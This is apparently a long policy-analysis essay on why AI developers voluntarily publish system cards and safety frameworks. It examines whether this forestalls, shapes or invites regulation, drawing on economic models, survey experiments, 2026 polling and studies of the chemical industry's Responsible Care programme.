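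AI developers' safety frameworks fit this model better than their system cards do, because a developer writes its framework before it knows the evaluation results. But the regulator in the model can see exactly how informative each policy is. A real legislator who mistakes a long document for an informative one would be satisfied with much less information, so "just enough" could be very little.

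### How much one silent company matters

The worked example uses the industry's average, but in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model the investor's return depends mostly on the more informative firm. They conclude that a government encouraging self-regulation may need only a few large companies to take part, rather than the whole industry. To show how hard it is to get everyone to join, they describe a voluntary disclosure scheme for Dutch real-estate funds, in which the regulator required 75% of the funds to take part. After five years there was still no overall agreement, although some funds had been more willing than others.

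When one company reports that its model can help with a cyberattack, legislators learn something about other models of similar ability, but not whether other companies' safeguards work. A legislator worried about catastrophe may care most about the least careful developer, rather than the average or best one. In that case, one company's silence could lead to a law that applies to all of them. The California Legislature gave some support to this view when it justified SB 53 partly by noting that not all developers were reporting adequately.

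Developers could coordinate disclosure through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members include every major frontier developer except xAI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The Forum coordinates risk management among its members, but it has no statutory authority and can't make anyone join. It could help willing companies agree on a common level of disclosure, but it has no obvious way to deal with a company that prefers to free-ride.

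### Regulators who prefer to wait

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a firm that can regulate itself at any moment and a regulator that can impose a rule at any moment. Both prefer self-regulation to a public rule because a rule brings extra costs, such as paperwork for the firm and monitoring for the regulator, but the firm would most like to do nothing.

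If the regulator expected the firm to act soon, it would wait, and if the firm knew the regulator would wait, it would have no reason to act. In the only equilibrium, each therefore acts at a random time. The firm is just likely enough to act that the regulator doesn't mind waiting, so part of the benefit of self-regulation is lost to delay.

Surprisingly, the formulas imply that a public rule becomes more likely when regulating costs the regulator more. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, *s* the public benefit of regulation and *q* the regulator's extra cost. The firm regulates itself at a yearly rate of *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*. The regulator acts at a rate of *rc*/*k*, where *c* is what self-regulation costs the firm and *k* is the extra burden of a public rule. If *r* is 5%, *s* is 3, and *q*, *c* and *k* are each 1, the expected wait is 6.7 years and the chance that it ends in a public rule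 is one third. If *q* rises to 1.5, the expected wait grows to 10 years and the chance of a public rule rises to one half. A regulator with higher costs is more patient, so the firm delays, and the regulator more often has to act.

In the worked example, by contrast, a more expensive law meant less disclosure and no law. The results differ because Maxwell and colleagues let firms offer a partial measure that settles whether there will be a law, whereas in Egorov and Harstad's model self-regulation is all or nothing and the regulator can always act later. AI developers can disclose as much or as little as they choose, which fits the first model better. But legislatures meet every year and can reconsider a failed bill, so a level of disclosure that prevents a law in one session may not do so in the next.

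Egorov and Harstad then add an activist group that can organise a boycott. A boycott hurts both the firm and the activists, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If no regulator is active, the firm regulates itself to prevent or end the boycott. Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform in 1995 after a Greenpeace campaign cut sales at its German petrol stations by as much as 40%. If a regulator is active, a boycott makes a public rule more likely but doesn't make the firm regulate itself any sooner. Years of boycotts over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary change, and several governments eventually intervened.

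The presence of a regulator also changes who benefits from voluntary action. According to the published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), when no regulator is active, activists gain from private pressure and firms lose, and the reverse holds when one is. Activists therefore have reason to welcome voluntary disclosure where no legislature is likely to act, and to be suspicious of it where a legislature is already considering a bill.

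It is not obvious which of the two situations applies to AI. In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (2018), a summary for general readers, Egorov and Harstad expect boycotts in competitive industries, where customers can easily switch, and regulation in concentrated ones. Only a few companies develop frontier models, which suggests regulation. But a chatbot subscriber can switch to another chatbot in minutes, so a boycott would not be hard to join.

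### How believable the threat must be

A threat of regulation has these effects only if firms believe it. In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, the regulator's threat is empty unless the law's benefits would exceed its costs. Political opposition can make even a worthwhile law an empty threat.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to firms that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated such schemes as a cheap way to avoid a law that would otherwise pass. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. Similarly, when AI developers sign a voluntary agreement with a government, they may have signed because they feared a law, or the government may have offered the agreement because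 it couldn't pass one.

The threat can also come from government pressure rather than a bill. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes American companies under heavy pressure to cooperate with measures that the Trump administration calls voluntary. The administration had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which the federal government had earlier used to require AI companies to disclose information, but companies still needed to keep the government happy. This kind of pressure could lead companies to share a good deal with officials privately, but it gives them less reason to inform the public, because it is officials they have to satisfy.

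### Other political reasons to disclose

When a law is possible, a developer may disclose findings to influence what the law contains rather than to prevent it. If the leading companies already publish system cards in a certain form, legislators can copy that form into a statute, and companies that use it will need little extra work to comply. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. Such standards could replace a law or become part of one, so the argument is compatible with wanting either to prevent a law or to influence its contents.

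Another developer may want to bring about a law. Alarming test results give legislators a reason to act, and a company whose leaders believe that AI is dangerous could publish them partly for that purpose. A company may also support a law out of self-interest. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Lyon and Salant in which activists first force individual firms to regulate themselves. A firm that has had to cut its emissions then wants its competitors to do the same, so it supports a law it would otherwise have opposed. An AI developer that spends months on safety tests while others release quickly is in a similar position. In this case voluntary action makes regulation more likely, because it gives the company a reason to support a law.

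A company may also support regulation to burden its competitors. Innes and Sam include this among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, citing earlier work on how firms benefit from standards that raise rivals' costs. A developer that already has a large testing team would pay little extra under a disclosure law, while one without such a team would have to build it. The American state laws set thresholds that spare smaller companies most or all of the duties, so they poorly fit the common accusation that large developers support regulation to burden start-ups. The competitors who would bear new costs are mostly other large companies that have published less.

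Another explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, for instance if officials depend on companies for information, technical help and future jobs. Disclosure could contribute to capture in AI because government testers need the developers' models and often their expertise. A developer that generously supplies both may gain influence over which tests the government considers adequate. Capture can occur even under laws that look strict, since a captured regulator can enforce them leniently.

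The same behaviour can support more than one of these explanations. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sharing models with national testing bodies when no rule required it. Hersey interpreted this as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules, which is forestalling. Hersey also described OpenAI and Anthropic as building cosier relationships with the testers, a possible sign of capture. But a company with no political aim might also share a dangerous finding about pathogens privately, because publishing it could help an attacker.

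Historians of American finance have a similar disagreement about why many companies published financial information before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required it. Suijs and Wielhouwer contrast Benston, who argued that markets were already working, with Merino and Neimark, who argued that companies had disclosed partly to avoid harsher regulation. If Merino and Neimark are right, comparing companies before and after the law understates the effect of regulation, because the threat had already changed their behaviour. Similarly, if AI developers' system cards look much the same before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, that wouldn't prove the law had made no difference.

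### Voluntary commitments with penalties

The models so far treat voluntary action mainly as a way to avoid a law. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead examines whether commitments can work better than a rule that applies to everyone.

In their model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. If skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones:

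- When the risk of disaster is above about 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they skip precautions even though they would do better collectively by taking them.
- Below about 33%, skipping precautions is better for the developers collectively as well as individually.

A blanket penalty slows any developer that skips precautions. This helps in the middle zone if the penalty is effective, but in the low-risk zone it discourages risks that Han and colleagues consider worth taking, and they call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid the problem by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk in advance.

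In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can promise to take precautions before a race begins. The promise binds only if both make it, and a penalty slows down anyone who breaks it but doesn't apply to developers who never promised. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies do well. When risk was low, developers who openly refused to commit prevailed. As risk rose to intermediate levels, the developers who prevailed were those who took precautions only if the other side also committed, and who punished broken promises. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties, and in both versions commitments did better overall than blanket punishment.

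The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. That is why Han and colleagues can treat a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, and a blanket rule would less often be excessive. The assumption seems a serious limitation for the catastrophic risks that frontier developers test for.

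The model also favours commitments by assuming a short race between only two developers, each able to tell whether the other kept its promise. Real developers would need something like verified disclosure to know that, which the model doesn't include. It also has no legislature, so it can't show whether commitments would forestall a law. In the model, cheats survive when punishment is inefficient, so commitments depend heavily on penalties. The American state laws use part of this design by letting large developers write their own frameworks and fining them for violations, though a large developer can't escape the duty by refusing to make a promise.

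### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different behavior by developers. The table's predictions about forestalling regulation follow mostly from the models above, and the others are inferences from each motive. The last row is the comparison case, in which developers disclose only for the commercial, legal and personal reasons that would exist without any threat of regulation.

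Timing alone can't show whether a company discloses to forestall a law or to shape it, because either motive would lead it to disclose more as a bill becomes likely. Lobbying is better evidence, although a company can oppose a strict state bill while supporting a mild federal one. Conduct after a law passes also helps distinguish the two motives, because a company that disclosed only to forestall the law has little reason to exceed the legal minimum, unless it fears a stricter law.

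| Explanation | Timing | Content | Industry coverage | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling a law | Rises when a law becomes a real possibility; falls if the threat fades or the law becomes certain | Just enough to satisfy legislators, and less than the law would require | Uneven; some companies free-ride | Against binding rules, citing voluntary practice |
| Shaping a coming law | Rises once a law looks likely and continues during drafting | Formats and thresholds that legislators could copy | Leading companies first, often through shared standards | For a law based on current practice; against stricter versions |
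| Bringing a law about | Can begin before any serious bill exists | Alarming findings, and evidence that voluntary measures are inadequate | One or a few companies | For binding rules, even ones that are costly to the company |
| Burdening competitors | When a company is ahead of its competitors in testing | Expensive practices that competitors lack | Leading companies; competitors resist | For duties that cost competitors more; against exemptions for them |
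| Regulatory capture | Continuous, including after a law has passed | More private sharing and technical help than public findings | Companies with the closest access to officials | For standards written by industry and flexible enforcement |
| No regulatory motive | Follows product launches, fundraising and lawsuits | Results that customers, investors or researchers value | Varies with each company's customers and results | No particular connection with disclosure |

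## Experiments on voluntary action and demand for regulation

Voluntary action can forestall a law only if it makes somebody want the law less. Maxwell and colleagues' model assumes that people respond this way. Researchers have since tested the assumption by telling people about companies' voluntary efforts and asking whether they still want a law. The results conflict, and the experiments concern insecticides, plastic and eggs rather than AI.

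### Voluntary action by a whole industry

For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States about six possible rules. Five would have banned bluefin tuna, plastic food containers, genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides, and wind turbines in places where they might kill birds. The sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

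On each issue, respondents read an argument for the rule and an argument against it, then said how much they supported it. They then imagined that companies had acted voluntarily, and answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether all companies in the industry took part or only half, and whether the action was ambitious or modest. For plastic containers, the ambitious action was 70% recycled content and the modest one was 30%. Finally, respondents considered the same action with the other level of participation.

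The table shows how much support for the rule fell on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures come from Malhotra and colleagues' supplement and use only the first voluntary scenario each person saw on an issue.

| Group | Respondents | All firms, ambitious | All firms, modest | Half of firms, ambitious | Half of firms, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 (2013) | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
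| People who had signed a climate petition | 1,722 (2014) | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
| Government officials | 923 (2015) | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

The 1,708 voters, surveyed in April 2014, also cared more about how many companies took part than about how much those companies did, and they barely distinguished ambitious action from modest action.

Across the six issues, modest action by every company reduced activists' support for regulation by 12 to 15 points, while ambitious action by half of the companies reduced it by only 3 to 6. These results don't fit the idea that people respond to an industry's average effort. In the tuna scenarios, either all companies stayed out of 20% of the waters or half of them stayed out of 40%, and both would protect about as many fish if the companies were the same size. In the wind turbine scenarios, ambitious action by half the industry would save slightly more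 birds than modest action by all of it.

In 2016, Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials to find out how many companies had to take part. Support for regulation fell by 4 points when half the companies took part, 2 points at 55%, 4 at 75%, 8 at 95% and 14 at 100%. The last 5% of companies therefore reduced support more than the 20% before them. If one company in an industry of six refused to join, participation would be 83%. A straight line between the results for 75% and 95% gives a fall of about 6 points at that level, less than half the fall at full participation.

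In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported that voluntary action reduced demand for regulation only when nearly all companies joined. In the published version, they claim only that the effect was strongest when all companies did. The weaker claim is justified because part of the difference between full and partial participation comes from the order of the questions. Action by half the industry did not change support for regulation among Audubon supporters who had already considered action by the whole industry, but it slightly reduced support among those who considered half the industry first.

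In a summary of the study for general readers, Malhotra (2019) described simulations of the resulting political contest. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, in 16% when all companies took modest action, and in 4% when all took ambitious action. He concluded that industry-wide greenwashing (a show of environmental concern backed by little action) may be effective. The AI equivalent would be every developer publishing a short, reassuring system card.

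The results for officials matter most here, since officials write and enforce the rules. But 76% of the first sample worked in local government, mostly in roles such as council member and mayor, though Malhotra and colleagues found similar effects at each level of government. Only 9% of those invited completed the survey. Officials can also answer a survey without the pressure from a party, donors and constituents that a vote on a bill can bring.

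Asking people for their opinion first might change how they respond to the scenario. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with about 4,000 more people, some of whom saw no opening question. The effects were nearly the same.

### When voluntary action increases support

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. In contrast to the work above, it found that announced changes can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. People who hear that a company has changed its practices might think the problem is under control, or they might realise for the first time that there is a problem worth legislating about.

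*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports that what appears to be the same research found a moderate increase in support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. This is plausible, because a conservative who distrusts environmental groups may take a law more seriously when a large company already does what the law would require.

Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and pledges. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some also learned whether the company supported or opposed a proposed deposit scheme for bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the scheme. They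 improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but didn't make its position on the scheme more persuasive.

For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which opinions should be easy to change. They returned to neonicotinoid insecticides, which few people have firm views about. Malhotra and colleagues had found a large fall in support for regulation on this subject. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared different people, and by about 5 when they compared the same people before and after reading.

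The total effect is small, probably because it combines two opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support.

| Experiment | Voluntary action | Proposed law | Change in support for the law |
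|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Imagined action by all or half of an industry | Mostly bans, much stricter than the voluntary action | Down 8 to 20 points among activists and officials if all firms joined; down 1 to 6 if half did |
| Dana and Nadler | Announced changes in corporate practice | A law requiring the same practice | Can rise, depending on political orientation |
| Kim and colleagues: Coca-Cola | Real pledges by one company | Deposit scheme for bottles | No significant change |
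| Kim and colleagues: Walmart | Real efforts by one company | Two kinds of insecticide ban and a labelling rule | Up about 3 points |
| Kim and colleagues: repeat of the earlier experiment | Action by a whole industry | Insecticide regulation | No significant change; down less than 2 points among people who passed a check on the information they had read |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Malhotra and colleagues offered voluntary action as a substitute for a stricter law. A person who is told that every food company will label genetically modified products has some reason to stop demanding a ban. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring a practice that companies had already adopted, and the companies' adoption of it is evidence that such laws are practical.

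The number of companies also differed. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which appears to describe the project behind Dana and Nadler's article, examines how McDonald's decision to stop selling eggs from caged hens affects its customers' support for a ban on cages. Other restaurants can still buy those eggs after McDonald's stops, so a ban would change much more than it would if all companies had already acted.

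These differences can't explain why Kim and colleagues found almost no effect when they repeated the earlier experiment with a whole industry. The public may have become more familiar with corporate pledges since 2014, or the original effect may have come partly from its wording, which included the statement that companies "do more than what the government requires". The repeat deserves considerable weight because its sample was large enough to detect small effects. But it covered only one issue and only the general public, so it doesn't overturn the large effects on activists and officials, although relying on their exact size would be rash.

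For AI, distinguishing voluntary action that substitutes for a law from voluntary action that serves as a template for one seems more useful than averaging all the results. Suppose every frontier developer publishes detailed system cards. A legislator might conclude that a licence for each new model is unnecessary, and also that a law requiring system cards would be cheap and workable. Voluntary disclosure would then forestall the stricter law and help pass the milder one. California's SB 53 fits this pattern, which the experiments didn't test.

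### Whether people notice what is missing

The effect of a disclosure also depends on how people interpret its omissions. The unravelling argument assumes that they treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more for a higher guess. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers guessed too high after silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

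Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback. They may learn what a developer left out years later from a lawsuit, or never. Selective disclosure could therefore reassure people more than it should. However, the game was much simpler than a political debate, where journalists and rival companies can point out omissions.

No published survey experiment appears to have measured how AI companies' voluntary commitments or safety reports affect support for regulation. In the nearest one, from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some learned that there were safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some learned that there were none, and some learned nothing about safeguards. All participants then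 rated their support for the project.

On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers' average support was 0.54 when they were told there were safeguards, −0.60 when told there were none, and 0.52 when told nothing about them. The public's averages, calculated from the distribution of answers, were 0.25, −0.70 and 0.04 in the same order. In both groups, people told nothing about safeguards therefore answered more like those told there were safeguards than those told there were none.

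This resembles the laboratory result, but here it was the researchers who did not disclose the information, and they had no motive to hide it. The experiment also measured support for a project rather than for a law, and someone who approves of a company's safeguards may still want a legislature to require them.

A direct test of whether voluntary disclosure affects support for regulation would not be difficult. Researchers could give state legislators and their staff a summary of a real system card, randomly varying whether it includes alarming results and whether it says that all the major developers publish system cards. They could then ask how strongly participants support a disclosure law and a licensing law.

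### Polls in 2026

Americans prefer binding rules to voluntary measures when pollsters ask them to choose. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters favoured mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on AI policy, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but wording alone is unlikely to explain margins this wide.

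Americans have little trust in AI companies' political motives. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about rules that AI companies had proposed. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 43% thought the proposals were designed primarily to benefit the companies, and 9% primarily to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and a third weren't sure. The question wasn't about whether people believe a company's test results, but the answers suggest that many would be suspicious if a company cited those results as a reason not to legislate.

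Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to interpret the wide margins cautiously. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal combined an aim (safety or innovation), a rule-maker (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). The researchers varied these features at random so that they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

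People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference for governments over firms was only about a quarter as large. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese favoured governments, Brazilians slightly favoured firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. When people can weigh several features at once, they apparently care much less about who makes a rule than about what it is for. Self-regulation could therefore forestall some demand for regulation, since a scheme that people believed was about safety might satisfy many who would reject "voluntary review" in a simple poll.

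None of these surveys measures the effect of disclosure, because developers already publish system cards and a poll can't show how many people would want regulation if they didn't. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of American voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 56% wanted a federal agency to do so, against 14% who did not. After three years of system cards and safety frameworks, large majorities still prefer binding rules. Disclosure may have had no effect, or it may have reassured people while new incidents and more capable models alarmed them. Most respondents may also never have heard of a system card.

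Comparing different people in the same survey doesn't solve the problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) links greater trust in AI to lower support for government intervention, and greater trust in government to higher support. Even if disclosure made people trust AI more, it might not reduce demand for regulation, because people who trust AI may differ in many other ways from people who don't. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, which fits the Coca-Cola experiment, where a better reputation didn't make the company more persuasive.

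The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports one poll comparison that resembles an experiment. Among voters, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. People will evidently accept a milder law in place of a strict one if it deals with their concerns, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would accept a company's promise in place of a law.

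### Applying the environmental results to AI

The environmental experiments describe companies reducing harm. An AI developer that publishes an evaluation finding may instead be telling people about a danger they hadn't known about. Someone who reads that a model can help a novice with a pathogen could easily become more worried, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. An account of strong safeguards should resemble a voluntary environmental programme more closely. A typical system card contains both kinds of information, so it could raise or lower demand for regulation.

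Universal participation is also harder to achieve in AI than to describe in a survey. But respondents read only a percentage and a brief description of what companies had agreed to do. AI developers could claim full participation by signing a vague pledge, and respondents' weak reaction to the difference between modest and ambitious action suggests that many people wouldn't look much further. Outside verification might therefore be more useful for showing when a pledge has reassured people too easily than for reassuring them.

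Public attention to AI probably limits the effect. Kim and colleagues chose insecticides partly because few people had settled opinions about them, yet they still moved support for regulation by only a few points. AI is much more prominent, and 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expected it to become more important politically. A company's system card competes for attention with news of accidents, job losses and warnings from its former employees. Voluntary disclosure therefore seems unlikely to greatly reduce the general public's demand for AI regulation.

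How officials and activists respond is harder to judge. They follow the subject more closely than voters, so they are more likely to know what developers have published, but also what is missing from it. Kim and colleagues point out that their experiments don't show whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators, or persuade activists to campaign for changes at companies instead of changes in the law. Either effect could prevent a law even if voters' views stayed the same.

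## Evidence from voluntary disclosure in other industries

In the experiments on plastic, insecticides and eggs, participants read what companies had promised or done but could not check it. Researchers who study real industries can sometimes check companies' claims against their behavior. For greenhouse gases and toxic chemicals, they have compared companies' voluntary disclosures with their emissions, and companies that joined voluntary schemes with those that did not.

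Companies choose whether to take part in these schemes, which weakens all of these comparisons. Companies that join because they have a pollution problem may look worse than those outside the scheme, even if it is helping them. The scheme will also look more effective than it is if companies join when they were about to clean up anyway.

### Regulatory threat and climate questionnaires

Maxwell and colleagues tested the effect of regulatory threat on companies' conduct, specifically their toxic releases, rather than on disclosure. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) is closer to the question about AI developers because it examines whether companies answered questionnaires about their climate strategies. It compares companies under different amounts of pressure from shareholders and from threatened regulation.

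The working-paper version, *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, reports evidence that companies became more open when they were under pressure themselves, and also when other companies were, which is a spillover effect. Spillovers fit the forestalling explanation fairly well, since a company that sees regulators threaten a neighbouring industry may expect to be next. But Reid and Toffel started from a different theory, in which activists gradually change what managers regard as normal. Both theories predict that managers would answer the questionnaire, whether because they fear a law or because they have come to think that decent companies disclose.

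A more serious problem is that legislators are likely to threaten heavy emitters, which also get more questions from investors, journalists and customers, so some of the apparent effect of regulation may come from this other attention. The study is reasonable evidence that companies disclose more under political pressure, but their answers to the questionnaire may be inaccurate.

### Reported reductions and actual emissions

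The US Department of Energy ran a registry, created under the Energy Policy Act of 1992, where companies could voluntarily report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared participants' reported reductions with their actual emissions, and also compared participants with non-participants.

Selective disclosure let companies report reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants cut their emissions more than participants did, according to a summary of *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*. *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, a University of Michigan press release on an earlier version of the study, reported that about 60% of participating companies had increased their emissions. Lyon blamed loopholes in the reporting rules.

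A company could produce this result without lying. Suppose a power company closes an old generator and cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 2 million tonnes a year, then expands another plant and adds 5 million. If it reports only the closure, its entry is true, but its total emissions have risen by 3 million tonnes a year.

Because companies chose whether to join, it is hard to conclude that the registry caused emissions to rise. A power company in a growing region sells more electricity and emits more, and may therefore want the good publicity of joining. It could also argue that its emissions would have risen further without the projects it reported. Even so, anyone who took a reported reduction to mean that a company's total emissions were falling would often have been wrong.

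Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, note recent evidence against the idea that poor performers simply hide bad news. They find support for another explanation, based on whether environmental information matters to a company's finances.

### How Responsible Care worked

Researchers have studied Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's main trade association, more closely than most voluntary schemes. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The association launched the programme in October 1989 and required all members to take part.

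The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required certain procedures but didn't specify how far companies had to cut pollution. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the waste code by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements. AI safety frameworks began in much the same way.

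Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* cites Givel, who used once-confidential documents from the association to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The statistical studies test whether members polluted less than they otherwise would have, not whether the programme staved off regulation.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals,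 and they polluted more than similar companies.

After 1990, members improved their position relative to similar companies more slowly than non-members did. The difference was small, about 6% of a standard deviation per year, and was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That method relies here on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress relative to non-members.

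King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The table uses their estimates to show by how many percentage points the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose after 1990.

| Unit and method | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 | 2 |
| Companies, allowing for permanent differences | 12 | 1 |
| Plants | 13 | 6 |
| Plants, allowing for permanent differences | 19 | 11 |

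Members improved less than non-members on every measure. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than before. This fits the company figures but not the plant figures, which show that members, too, sped up. They suggest that the programme may have focused outside attention on non-members. If so, it changed how non-members behaved, and comparing the two groups would understate its benefit to the public. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period.

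The database may also be misleading, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made the members look dirtier at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that the earlier study relied on poor data about plants' output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They instead used the number of employees to adjust for plant size, and followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001.

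Because companies choose whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, pollution should fall at the Louisiana plant. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume this doesn't happen, though they ran statistical checks on their instruments.

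In one study of a voluntary industry programme, the main estimate of the effect on pollution per employee ranges from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase (95% confidence interval), which is compatible with no effect. In some versions of the analysis, members' pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to comparable plants. The researchers could attribute a significant reduction to the programme at only about 1% of participating plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later estimated, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, that membership raised pollution by 15.9%.

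The estimates vary too much with the sample and method to reliably indicate the size of any harm. The evidence on benefits is more consistent, since neither pair of researchers found that membership made plants cleaner on average.

From 1990 to 2000, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for non-members. This simple comparison makes the programme look effective, but members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that poor performers generally improved faster, perhaps because they had easy cuts left to make. The association could have published the two rates as proof that the programme worked, and both rates would have been accurate.

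### Disputes and later changes

Economists still disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find them quite effective, while others find them ineffective or "counter-productive". They put both studies of Responsible Care in the last group, which overstates King and Lenox's cautious conclusion.

The programme may have done better on safety than on pollution. Later researchers cite *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study of chemical plants, as evidence that self-regulation can help. One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident can destroy the company's own plant and injure its own workers, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people. AI developers could similarly do better at fixing faults that lose them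 customers than at reducing risks to the public.

The programme also changed. Its defenders replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution studies therefore describe an earlier, weaker version of the programme. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

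### When companies follow through

Responsible Care had weak outside enforcement throughout the years these studies cover, so the studies can't show how much enforcement would have helped. Short and Toffel (2010) provide better evidence in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when facilities that reported their own violations and committed to regulating themselves went on to comply better.

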